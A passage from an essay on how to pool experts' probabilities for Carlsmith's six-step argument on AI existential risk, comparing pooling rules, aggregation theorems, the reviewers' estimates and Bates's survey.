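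The logarithmic pool handles one kind of private evidence well. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people whose evidence rules out different outcomes. If each updates on their own evidence and they then pool, the result is the same as pooling their original opinions and updating on both pieces of evidence. But to pool this way, they have to share a probability for every outcome. If neither began by ruling anything out, the zeros show which outcomes each person's evidence rules out, and it would be easier to ask for the evidence directly.

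### Why single steps still don't commute

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and external Bayesianity covers conditioning. With the logarithmic pool, this lets an analyst pool the last step separately, but not the earlier ones in general. If the first five steps have happened, only two outcomes remain, and the logarithmic pool of two outcomes is the geometric mean of odds. For Aida and Bjorn that gives 76.8%, the same figure as pooling first.

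At step 5, three outcomes remain: the chain can stop at step 5, stop at step 6, or reach catastrophe. Step 5 happens in the last two, so its probability is a sum of two outcomes, and the logarithmic pool does not commute with adding outcomes together. In other words, it lacks marginalization. One therefore has to work backwards from the end of the chain. For each step,

pooled odds of step k = geometric mean of the experts' odds at step k × Cₖ

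Cₖ is the sum, over every way the chain can end once the first k steps have happened, of the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for that ending. After the last step nothing is left to disagree about, so C₆ = 1. If the experts disagree about what follows step k, Cₖ is below 1 by the inequality for sums of geometric means. For Aida and Bjorn at step 5, C₅ is √(0.1 × 0.99) + √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.41. The geometric mean of their odds is 3.32, so the pooled odds are 3.32 × 0.41, or about 1.36, and the pooled probability is 57.6%.

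From first to last, the six pooled steps are 31.9%, 32.8%, 35.4%, 42.6%, 57.6% and 76.8%. Aida and Bjorn each gave one answer for all six steps, but the pooled figure more than doubles from the first step to the last because earlier steps are followed by more steps on which the two disagree.

The effect can change a probability that the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both put the first of two steps at 50%, but one puts the second at 10% and the other at 90%. The geometric means for stopping at the first step, stopping at the second and catastrophe are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15. After rescaling, catastrophe has 18.75% and the first step has 37.5%, although both experts gave the first step 50%. Their disagreement about the second step lowers the pooled weight of both outcomes in which the first step happens, but stopping at the first step keeps its full weight because the list includes no disagreement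 about what follows from it.

So a chain needs both adding outcomes and conditioning, but the linear pool commutes only with adding outcomes and the logarithmic pool only with conditioning. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) cites a theorem by Christian Genest that no rule can commute with both if it also respects unanimity and does not simply copy one expert.

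One way to avoid the conflict is to give up on a single figure. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana pool opinions into a set of probability distributions and show that this kind of pooling commutes with conditioning. If the set contains every weighted average of Aida's and Bjorn's distributions, the group's probability of catastrophe runs from one in a million to 94%. This approach is consistent, but a range is of little use to somebody who needs a single number.

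### The result depends on the list of outcomes

Because the logarithmic pool lacks marginalization, its answer depends on how finely the analyst lists the outcomes. Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore define the pool only relative to a specified list. Aida and Bjorn's pooled risk is 0.4% when the list has two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 0.7% when it has seven.

A longer list of outcomes can change the figure much more. Suppose each expert would give the same probability for a step whatever happened at the others. An analyst could then list all 64 combinations of the six steps happening or not happening. The logarithmic pool over that list gives a 20.6% chance that all six happen, the same as pooling each step first with the geometric mean of odds. The two match because, when every expert treats the steps as independent, the pooled distribution is the product of the separately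 pooled steps. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two independent events. One person puts them at 50% and 50%, and another at 80% and 60%. The logarithmic pool over the four combinations gives the events 66.7% and 55.1%, and gives both together 36.7%, which is the product.

The inequality for sums shows which way the choice of list can move the pooled risk. Splitting one way of avoiding catastrophe into several cannot raise the total of the geometric means for avoiding it, so after rescaling the pooled risk rises or stays the same. Splitting the catastrophe into several kinds lowers the pooled risk or leaves it the same.

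At least with the seven-outcome list, the logarithmic pool's figure always lies between those from the two orders of the geometric mean of odds. It can't be below the multiply-first figure, because multiplying first is the logarithmic pool with two outcomes, and the longer list only splits up "no catastrophe". It also can't be above the pool-first figure. Each Cₖ is at most 1, so the pooled odds at each step are at most the geometric mean of the experts' odds at that step, and the product of the steps is at most the pool-first product. The ratio formula for the two orders therefore also limits how far the logarithmic pool can be from either.

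With longer lists this guarantee fails. Suppose two experts agree that the first of two steps has a 50% chance, and that the second has a 50% chance if the first happens. Both put the catastrophe at 25%, and both orders give 25%. They disagree only about how likely the second step would be if the first did not happen, which one puts at 1% and the other at 99%. The logarithmic pool over all four combinations of the steps happening or not gives the catastrophe 42%. The increase comes entirely from a disagreement about a world in which the catastrophe can't happen. Carlsmith's chain avoids the problem only because it doesn't include such probabilities, such as how likely each later step would be if the incentives to build such systems were weak.

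### Pooling the tables of a network

Statisticians and computer scientists met the same conflict when they tried to combine experts' models. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the early work on pooling rules, most of which dealt with whole distributions. Pennock and Wellman studied Bayesian networks, diagrams of events with arrows from each event to those that depend on it directly. Each event has a table of its probabilities, conditional on the events that point to it. A chain of steps is a simple Bayesian network, and pooling first means pooling each table separately.

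Their example shows that the answer then depends on which event comes first. Two people judge events A and B. The first gives A 20%, and gives B 40% if A happens and 60% if it does not. The second gives 80%, 80% and 30%. Averaging the tables gives A 50% and B given A 60%, so the chance of both is 30%. If we start from B instead, the same opinions imply that the first person gives B 56% and A given B about 14%, and the second gives 70% and about 91%. Averaging these gives 63% and 52.9%, so the chance of both is 33.3%. Multiplying each person's probabilities before averaging gives 8% and 64%, with a mean of 36%, whichever event comes first.

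Pennock and Wellman prove that the trouble isn't specific to averages. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The pooled distribution depends only on the experts' full distributions, and not on the order in which anyone lists the events.
- The group's table for each event comes from applying the rule to the experts' tables for that event.
- If all the experts hold the same distribution, the group holds it too.
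- The rule does not always copy one expert.

The proof places the same event first in one ordering and last in another. The rule therefore has to commute with adding the probabilities of outcomes, when the event comes first, and with conditioning on everything else, when it comes last. Dalkey's and Genest's results imply that only a rule that copies one expert can do both. The unrescaled geometric mean is exempt from the theorem only because the probabilities it produces generally don't sum to one.

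Other rules besides averaging can also destroy an independence on which all the experts agree. In *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983), a reply to Robert Laddaga, Lehrer and Wagner showed that the problem affects any rule in which the group's probability for each proposition depends only on the experts' probabilities for it, unless the rule is a dictatorship or violates another condition that both sides wanted. Pennock and Wellman report a stronger theorem from a 1987 paper by Genest and Carl Wagner. It covers rules in which the pooled probability of each outcome depends, apart from rescaling, only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome. With at least five outcomes, only a dictatorship among these rules keeps every independence on which the experts agree. The logarithmic pool keeps the independence of two events if their four combinations are the only outcomes,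 as in the 36.7% example, but it can lose that independence once a third event depends on both.

For a chain of steps, these independence theorems matter less than the theorem about tables, because the steps need not be independent.

### Fixing the order of the steps

Faria and Smith reject the first condition on Pennock and Wellman's list. They think the argument that a rule should work only on full distributions is weak, because such a rule can't account for one expert knowing more about one variable and another expert knowing more about a different one. They ask the group to first agree on an order for the variables, normally the order in time or the causal order, and then pool each variable conditional on the ones that affect it.

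Their requirement is conditional external Bayesianity: for each variable, and for each possible state of the variables that directly affect it, pooling must commute with updating on shared evidence about that variable. They impose it under these conditions:

- The experts agree which variables directly affect which, and the diagram is decomposable, meaning that any two variables that both affect a third are themselves linked.
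- Every expert gives a positive probability density to every possible value.
- The evidence splits into separate parts, each of which bears only on one variable and its direct causes.

The rule must be a logarithmic pool at each variable if three more conditions hold: each variable's range can be divided into at least four parts of non-zero size, the rule respects unanimity, and the pooled density at a value depends, apart from rescaling, only on the experts' densities at that value and on the state of the causes. The weights must sum to one at each variable, but they can differ between variables and depend on the values of earlier ones.

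A yes-or-no step has only two possible values, not the four this theorem requires, so the theorem does not prove that the logarithmic pool is the only choice for a chain like Carlsmith's. But pooling each step by the geometric mean of odds meets the requirement. Faria and Smith therefore give a formal defence of pooling first with that rule, and of giving an economist more weight on incentives and an engineer more weight on alignment.

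The defence is limited because evidence about a late step can also bear on an early one, and experts who disagree about the late step will disagree about how strongly. Faria and Smith deal with this by updating backwards. The group pools the last variable first, uses the result to determine what the evidence implies for the variable before it, and repeats this back to the start of the chain. The final result is then the same whether the experts pool before or after they see the evidence, provided that each variable's weights depend only on its direct causes. The group is externally Bayesian in the strict sense, without any agreement to update backwards, only if no variable affects another.

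The order of the variables also matters, because each order has its own class of pooling rules. If n variables all affect one another, there are n! possible orders, or 720 for six steps. Faria and Smith think that time and causation will usually determine the order. That is reasonable for Carlsmith's last steps, since disempowerment has to come before the catastrophe it causes. It is less clear for the incentives to build advanced systems and the difficulty of aligning them, which an analyst could ask about in either order.

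### Premises and conclusions

The jurors in the doctrinal paradox faced a similar choice. They could vote on each premise and derive the verdict from the results, which is a premise-based procedure, or vote directly on the verdict, which is a conclusion-based one. Pooling first resembles the premise-based procedure, and multiplying first resembles the conclusion-based one.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, extend the premise-based approach to probabilities. The group's probability for each premise depends only on the experts' probabilities for that premise. The group then derives its other probabilities from these and an estimate of how the premises are correlated. One reason they give is that beliefs about premises shape beliefs about conclusions and not the reverse, so an expert's opinion about a conclusion adds nothing relevant to their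 opinion about a premise. They also argue that agreement about a conclusion can be spurious, because people may reach it on incompatible grounds. The two experts described earlier agree in this way, since both put the chain at 16%, but one gives the first step 20% and the second 80%, while the other gives the reverse.

With yes-or-no votes, the premise-based approach can lead to dictatorship if the premises have certain logical connections. With probabilities, Dietrich and List show that similar connections lead only to a weighted arithmetic mean on the premises, with the same weights for every premise. Their theorems take a finite set of premises that contains the negation of each of its members. How closely connected the premises must be depends on how much unanimity the rule has to respect:

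| Certainty that the rule must keep when all the experts share it | Premises for which only a weighted arithmetic mean works |
|---|---|
| About any event at all | More than four events, not counting the certain and the impossible one, that are not nested |
| About one premise, given another | Some three or more premises can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can |
| About a single premise | A series of entailments, with other premises as assumptions, leads from each premise to every other, and some three or more premises divide up all the possibilities between them |

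The conditions in the first two rows are necessary and sufficient, while those in the third are sufficient. Premises are nested if, leaving aside negations, they can be ordered so that each is a special case of the one before. Six events with no logical links between them are not nested, and with their negations they make twelve events. For these events, the first kind of unanimity allows only an arithmetic mean, while the other two kinds also allow other rules.

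The theorems concern probabilities of events, so they don't apply directly to Carlsmith's six figures, which are conditional probabilities. They do apply if the premises are "the first step happens", "the first two steps happen" and so on up to all six. These events are nested, and Dietrich and List prove that for nested premises some rules other than the arithmetic mean meet even the strongest unanimity requirement.

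The geometric mean of probabilities is one of them. For Aida and Bjorn it gives 31.5% for the first step happening, 9.9% for the first two and 0.1% for all six. Each figure is smaller than the one before, so the analyst can take the differences as the probabilities of stopping at each step. The seven outcomes then sum to 100% and the two orders still agree, which removes the conflict. But, as with a single yes-or-no question, the answer depends on which probabilities the analyst pools. The analyst could equally take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities that the chain has stopped by each step and assign the remainder to catastrophe. That rule meets the same requirements, but with the same twelve answers it gives a risk of 76% instead of 0.1%.

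## What happens with the published answers to Carlsmith's six steps?

Ten people have published an answer to each of Carlsmith's six steps. Their answers give a group risk of 1.4% to 10.6%, depending on the pooling rule and the order. Multiplying first gives almost twice the pool-first figure with the arithmetic mean, but half of it with the median and a third of it with the geometric mean of odds.

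### The reviewers and their answers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of Carlsmith's work. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews and a spreadsheet listing each reviewer's probabilities next to Carlsmith's own. Ten of the spreadsheet's thirteen rows have a number for every step.

| Person | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
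|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
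| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anon 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |

The ten are not a random sample, so a pooled figure from them doesn't estimate what any wider profession thinks. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy had approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with him in either direction. Others came through a general invitation to the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, or by other routes. When a reader asked why there were so few mainstream machine learning researchers, he answered that their reactions in particular had not been the priority.

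The numbers are also rough. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form reviewers filled in, warned that the claims were imprecise and asked only for a loose sense of how likely each one seemed.

Three reviewers are missing from the table. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered a shorter, three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His last answer covers everything from deployment to catastrophe, so it can't be split among the table's columns. David Wallace left the catastrophe step blank. Anon 2, an academic computer scientist, left alignment difficulty blank and gave several other answers only as bounds, such as "far below 1%" for disempowerment.

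Leaving out the reviewers who lack a complete set of estimates matters more when multiplying first. Pooling first requires each person's estimate for every step, but multiplying first requires only a total from each person, and Soares has one. Adding his 77% to the ten products would raise their arithmetic mean from 10.6% to 16.6%. Also adding Wallace's stated total of 2% and Anon 2's of under 0.001% would bring it to about 14%. The comparison uses the same ten people for both orders, so it excludes the most pessimistic reviewer.

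### One row and one column

The spreadsheet contains no pooled figures. Those that follow are fresh calculations from the sixty answers, without rounding in between.

Multiplying first starts with a row. For Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, the chain runs:

0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.435

His running product is 69.3% after incentives, 52.0% after alignment difficulty, 46.8% after high-impact failures, 44.4% after disempowerment and 43.5% after the final step. The other nine rows are calculated the same way.

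Pooling first starts with a column. Disempowerment shows the range of opinion best, since the answers run from 0.5% to 95%. Kokotajlo thought that damage on the scale of the previous step would very probably end in disempowerment, and he was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond. Aschenbrenner, at 20%, expected people to correct the failures fairly easily, because many competing actors would have AI systems and other new technology to help them. David Thorstad, a philosopher, doubted that the loss of control would be permanent. The four rules pool their ten answers as follows:

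- Arithmetic mean: the answers sum to 519.5%, and a tenth of that is 52.0%.
- Median: in order of size the answers are 0.5, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 64, 80, 90 and 95, so the two middle ones are both 50%.
- Geometric mean of probabilities: the tenth root of the product of the ten probabilities is 32.5%.
- Geometric mean of odds: the ten odds multiply to 0.436. The tenth root is 0.920, and 0.920 / 1.920 is 47.9%.

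The next table gives the results for all six columns.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 62.2% | 65% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Incentives | 68.5% | 80% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 51.0% | 57.5% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| High-impact failures | 58.3% | 64% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Disempowerment | 52.0% | 50% | 47.9% | 32.5% |
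| Catastrophe | 84.9% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| **Pool first** (product of the six) | 5.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| **Multiply first** (pool of the ten products) | 10.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Pooling first can make the choice of rule seem unimportant, because three of the four rules then give between 4.7% and 8.9%. The same three rules give between 1.5% and 10.6% when multiplying comes first.

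### Arithmetic mean: two people supply most of the total

Kokotajlo's product is 43.5%, and that of Eli Lifland, a forecaster, is 30.0%. Together they make up about 70% of the sum of the ten products and raise the mean to 10.6%, which is higher than seven of the ten products. Both people's answers are at or above the group mean at every step, so they add to the covariance that makes the two orders give different results.

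The table compares the two orders after each step. Its last column gives the combined weight that Kokotajlo and Lifland would have at that step if the analyst updated weights by Bayes' rule, as the linear pool does.

| Up to and including | Mean of running products | Product of step means | Joint weight at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 62.2% | 62.2% | 20% |
| Incentives | 40.9% | 42.6% | 23% |
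| Alignment difficulty | 24.1% | 21.7% | 31% |
| High-impact failures | 15.9% | 12.7% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 11.3% | 6.6% | 54% |
| Catastrophe | 10.6% | 5.6% | 68% |

After two steps, pooling first gives a slightly higher probability. Thorstad and Anon 1 think the technology is likely but the incentives to build it are weak, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel think the reverse, so the covariance between the answers to those two steps is negative. Multiplying first gives the higher probability once alignment difficulty is included, and the biggest jump comes at disempowerment, where the group's estimate is 52% with fixed weights and 71% with updated weights. The updated estimate is higher because Kokotajlo and Lifland, who answer 95% and 80%, together hold more than half the weight by then.

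The choice between 10.6% and 5.6% as the better summary depends on whether their early answers should have that much influence over the later ones. If the first four steps did happen, that would be some evidence for their general picture of AI, but people who expect AI to be common and harmless also expect the first two.

### Median: different people are low at different steps

Anon 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave 90% for timelines, 80% for alignment difficulty and 90% for disempowerment, all well above the median. But Anon 1 gave only 10% for high-impact failures, expecting warning signs and feedback to prevent them, so the product of the six answers is 2.3%. With the median answer of 64% for that step, the product would be 14.5%.

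The medians at each step multiply to 8.9%, but six of the ten people have totals of about 5% or less. The median total is 4.3%, halfway between Tarsney's 3.5% and Carlsmith's 5.1%. This gap can arise when people give their low answers at different steps, which lowers most of their totals but leaves the median at each step fairly high.

### Geometric mean of odds: one person lowers the total

At single steps, very high estimates offset very low ones. For disempowerment, Kokotajlo's 95% is odds of 19 and Anon 1's 90% is odds of 9, against Thorstad's odds of 1/199. Over the whole chain, nobody is close to certain of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's total has odds of only 0.77, because six high probabilities multiply to less than a half, while Thorstad's has odds of about one to 4.5 million. When the analyst multiplies first, no high total balances Thorstad's low one. The same thing happened with Aida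 and Bjorn's answers, with a larger gap.

The ratio formula shows that alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where Thorstad gives 0.1% and 0.5%, contribute most to the gap. Before rescaling, the pooled "yes" and "no" sum to 0.70 for alignment difficulty, 0.68 for disempowerment, and between 0.83 and 0.92 for each of the other four steps. The product of all six sums is 0.295. The same sum for the ten finished products is 0.895, so the pool-first figure is 0.895 / 0.295 = 3.03 times the multiply-first figure.

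The geometric mean of probabilities gives a risk of 1.4% in both orders, but the result depends on whether an analyst pools the chances of catastrophe or the chances of avoiding it. The geometric mean of the ten people's chances of avoiding catastrophe is 88.1%, which implies a risk of 11.9%, higher than any figure in the table of pooled results.

### Removing one reviewer

Thorstad's total is more than 10,000 times smaller than the next lowest. The table below shows how much the results depend on him, or on Kokotajlo, whose total is the highest. Each cell gives the multiply-first figure, then the pool-first figure.

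| Pooling rule | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6%, 5.6% | 11.8%, 7.5% | 6.9%, 4.2% |
| Median | 4.3%, 8.9% | 5.1%, 9.9% | 3.5%, 7.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5%, 4.7% | 5.1%, 9.6% | 1.0%, 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.4%, 1.4% | 4.7%, 4.7% | 0.9%, 0.9% |

Removing Thorstad more than triples the multiply-first figure from the geometric mean of odds, but raises the one from the arithmetic mean by only about a tenth. Removing Kokotajlo cuts both by about a third. With the geometric mean of odds, the arithmetic mean or the median, removing any one of the ten people doesn't change which order gives the higher figure. Only the geometric mean of odds guarantees this, because with it pooling first can never give a lower figure than multiplying first.

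The size of Thorstad's estimate, 0.00002%, is not a good enough reason to exclude it. One reader of the reviews found the number laughable and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who spreads 100% over millions of distinct possibilities has to give some of them very little, though this reader also thought some numbers in the spreadsheet were ridiculous. Thorstad had substantive objections too. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful.

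The roughness of the answers is a more serious problem. If Thorstad had given 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.5% to 1.9% when multiplying first and from 4.7% to 5.4% when pooling first. Both arithmetic-mean figures would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer asked for a loose impression may well not distinguish between 0.1% and 1%, so the geometric mean relies heavily on the precision of a rough answer.

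### Kokotajlo's other total

The spreadsheet also includes an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which reviewers did not have to calculate from their steps. For nine of the ten people, it is close to the product of their step probabilities. Kokotajlo gave 65%, about one and a half times his product of 43.5%. He said in the discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than his six answers implied, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, a name given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to errors that make a long product of step probabilities too low.

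Using 65% for Kokotajlo raises the multiply-first arithmetic mean from 10.6% to 12.7%. An analyst can't make the same correction to the pool-first figure, because a higher total doesn't identify which of his six answers was too low. Garfinkel's product was also lower than he expected. His stated total matches it at 0.4%, but he said he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Using 2% for him would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the mean.

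### How old the answers are

These estimates are several years old and don't all come from the same year. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, dated his answers August 2021, and most of the reviews appeared that December. Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Carlsmith's own row shows his April 2021 estimate, which he had replaced with a total above 10% before he added Lifland's row.

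At least two of the ten have since published new overall figures. Carlsmith gave his "double-digit" probability in 2025, and Kokotajlo has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70–80%. Neither gave new answers to the six steps with these figures, so the columns can't be updated. Lifland's often-repeated 35–40% comes from the same review as his 30% and also covers existential catastrophes from AI that don't follow the six steps. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, was still criticising attempts to prove that artificial agents would tend to seek power.

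The answers in the timelines column are probably the most out of date. In an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that humans would then probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who argued for a slower course, had a median of 2040 for full automation, which is still thirty years before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Carlsmith's first step is less demanding than full automation, yet Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had given it only a 25% and 30% chance, respectively, of happening by that deadline.

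If all ten now gave the timelines step 100% and kept their other answers, the arithmetic mean would be 15.2% when multiplying first and 9.0% when pooling first, and the geometric mean of odds would be 2.8% and 7.3%, respectively. Most of the gap would remain, because the largest disagreements are about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. But the other answers might also change. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. A reviewer who shares that view and now expects human-level AI decades earlier would have reason to raise their estimates for the later steps too.

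## How large was the gap in surveys and superforecaster panels?

Two larger groups have answered versions of Carlsmith's questions. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the geometric mean of odds gives 18.7% when pooling first and about 2.3% when multiplying first. That gap is about eightfold, compared with threefold for the ten reviewers. For twenty superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, the gap is also eightfold with the geometric mean of odds, and sevenfold with the median. With the arithmetic mean, the gap is less than twofold in all three groups.

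### Bates's survey

The survey comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by Alex Bates, a health economist who posted it online under the name Froolow. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that wanted arguments against its own views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The 42 respondents read forums and a blog where AI risk is a regular topic, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

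Bates changed Carlsmith's chain to fit the fund's question. The survey was conditional on AGI existing, so it had no timelines step. It also had no 2070 deadline, and Bates added a step to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse.

| Step, if the earlier steps have happened | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
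| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets access to resources or situations in which it could do great harm | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
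| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six pooled steps** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Pooled direct estimate** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The figures for the single steps and the direct estimate are geometric means of odds, so the products in the table come from pooling first and then multiplying. More than half of the difference between the two products comes from the disempowerment step. If the experts had given the full group's 57.0% for that step, their product would have been 22.2%.

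Bates replaced every answer of 0% with 1% and every answer of 100% with 99%, because a single answer of 0% or 100% would otherwise have determined the pooled odds. As the essay acknowledges, an answer of 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than one of 100%.

### Drawing each step from a different person

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, not 18.7%. It came from a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when plausible estimates imply there should be many. They picked a published estimate at random for each factor in the chain that determines the number of civilisations, and repeated this many times to see how widely the results varied.

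Bates did the same with the survey. Each run took the answer about incentives from one randomly chosen respondent, the answer about alignment from another, and so on, and then multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 runs, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 9.6%, while the geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the runs and 50% or more in around 5%.

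Shuffling the answers in this way breaks the link between one person's answers to different steps. With 42 people and six steps, there are 42⁶, or about 5.5 billion, ways to choose who answers each step, and only 42 of them use one person throughout. If we add up the answers to each step and multiply the six sums, we get the sum of the products for all these combinations, so the arithmetic mean over all the combinations is the product of the six step means. This is the pool-first figure, which the 5,000 random runs estimate. Bates later multiplied the six arithmetic means directly and got 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the runs.

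Shuffling can change the pooled estimate a lot, as it does for Aida and Bjorn, who answered 10% and 99% at every step. Their answers can form 64 chains, only two of which use one person's answers throughout. Bjorn's total of 94% has half the weight if we keep each person's answers together but only 1/64 after shuffling, so the arithmetic mean falls from 47% to 2.6%. The geometric mean of odds falls less, from 0.4% to 0.1%.

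### Keeping each person's answers together

After a reader asked how much the shuffling mattered, Bates also calculated the figures without it. Bates multiplied each respondent's six answers together, and the products had an arithmetic mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Shuffled runs | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
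| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% | 18.7% |

Bates described the 2.3% as a geometric mean of odds and explained that all the essay's geometric means were of odds, converted back into probabilities. Whether 0.023 is the odds or the probability makes little difference at such low values, because odds of 0.023 equal a probability of 2.25%.

Shuffling therefore explains little of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, since multiplying first brings the figure down to 2.3%. The remaining fall is small because the geometric mean of probabilities commutes with multiplication, so shuffling whose answers are multiplied together doesn't change it. Shuffling can change the geometric mean of odds only by changing the pooled chance of avoiding catastrophe.

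Even the fall from 2.3% to 1.6% may not be entirely due to shuffling. Some respondents left questions blank, and the shuffled runs drew only from actual answers. Bates thought the blanks explained some of the mismatch. If the spreadsheet skipped a blank when it multiplied a person's answers, it treated that step as certain, which would have made the unshuffled products too high. Bates roughly estimated that correlated answers might be lowering the shuffled result by about 50%.

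According to the essay, the headline figure is low because high draws can't make up for low ones. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product unchanged. This is true, but it applies equally to six answers from one person, so it explains why the typical product is low whether or not the answers are shuffled.

The headline figure also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates dropped the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of answers at each step, again at a reader's suggestion, the shuffled geometric mean rose to about 7%.

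### Objections to the shuffled figure

Several critics thought Bates should have pooled each forecaster's total. They argued that people who are more optimistic than others about one step tend to be more optimistic about the rest, because they have a different overall picture of AI. If one of Bjorn's early answers turns out to be wrong, we should trust his later answers less. Shuffling assumes instead that each answer is right or wrong independently of the same person's other answers.

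One of these critics proposed taking the geometric mean of odds of everybody's total. This gives 2.3% if each person's total is the product of their answers, which is close to the headline the critic was attacking, and 23.2% if it is their direct estimate, as in the first table. Bates considered the respondents consistent because their direct estimates roughly matched the product of their steps, but Bates compared the 23.2% with the pool-first figure of 18.7%. The pooled direct estimate is ten times the 2.3% from the respondents' own products.

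In response to the objection that answers to different steps were correlated, Bates presented a matrix of the correlations between each pair of steps. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly positive and mostly involving alignment difficulty. Bates took this as some evidence of a general tendency to optimism, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Weak correlations can still produce a large gap, because six steps make fifteen pairs. Suppose the standard deviation of the answers at every step is half the mean, and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.2. Each pair then adds about 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) to the multiply-first arithmetic mean, relative to the pool-first figure. Fifteen pairs add about 75%, ignoring interactions between three or more steps. In Bates's data the multiply-first figure was 78% higher. The matrix highlighted correlations that were statistically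 significant at the 5% level, but with 42 respondents that requires a correlation above about 0.3, so it would not have highlighted any of the fifteen correlations in this example.

Bates's other defence was a shortened model that merged two pairs of closely related steps, leaving four steps to shuffle. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This is weak evidence of independence, since the geometric mean would change little even if the answers were strongly correlated. The arithmetic mean would have been a better test.

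Another objection was that the geometric mean is the wrong summary if the runs represent worlds we might be living in. One critic imagined a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. The chance that both land heads is then either 1% or 49%. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is the arithmetic mean, 25%, so it is worth taking a bet that pays $80 on two heads and otherwise costs $20. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone relying on it would decline the bet. By this argument, the estimate from the shuffled runs should be about 9.6% rather than 1.6%.

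Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and replied that the distribution of risk mattered more than any average of it. Suppose a house seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and the owner then learns that houses wired by one particular electrician have a 50% chance and all others 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, and then either replace it or stop worrying. In the same way, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and to prepare a strategy for each case.

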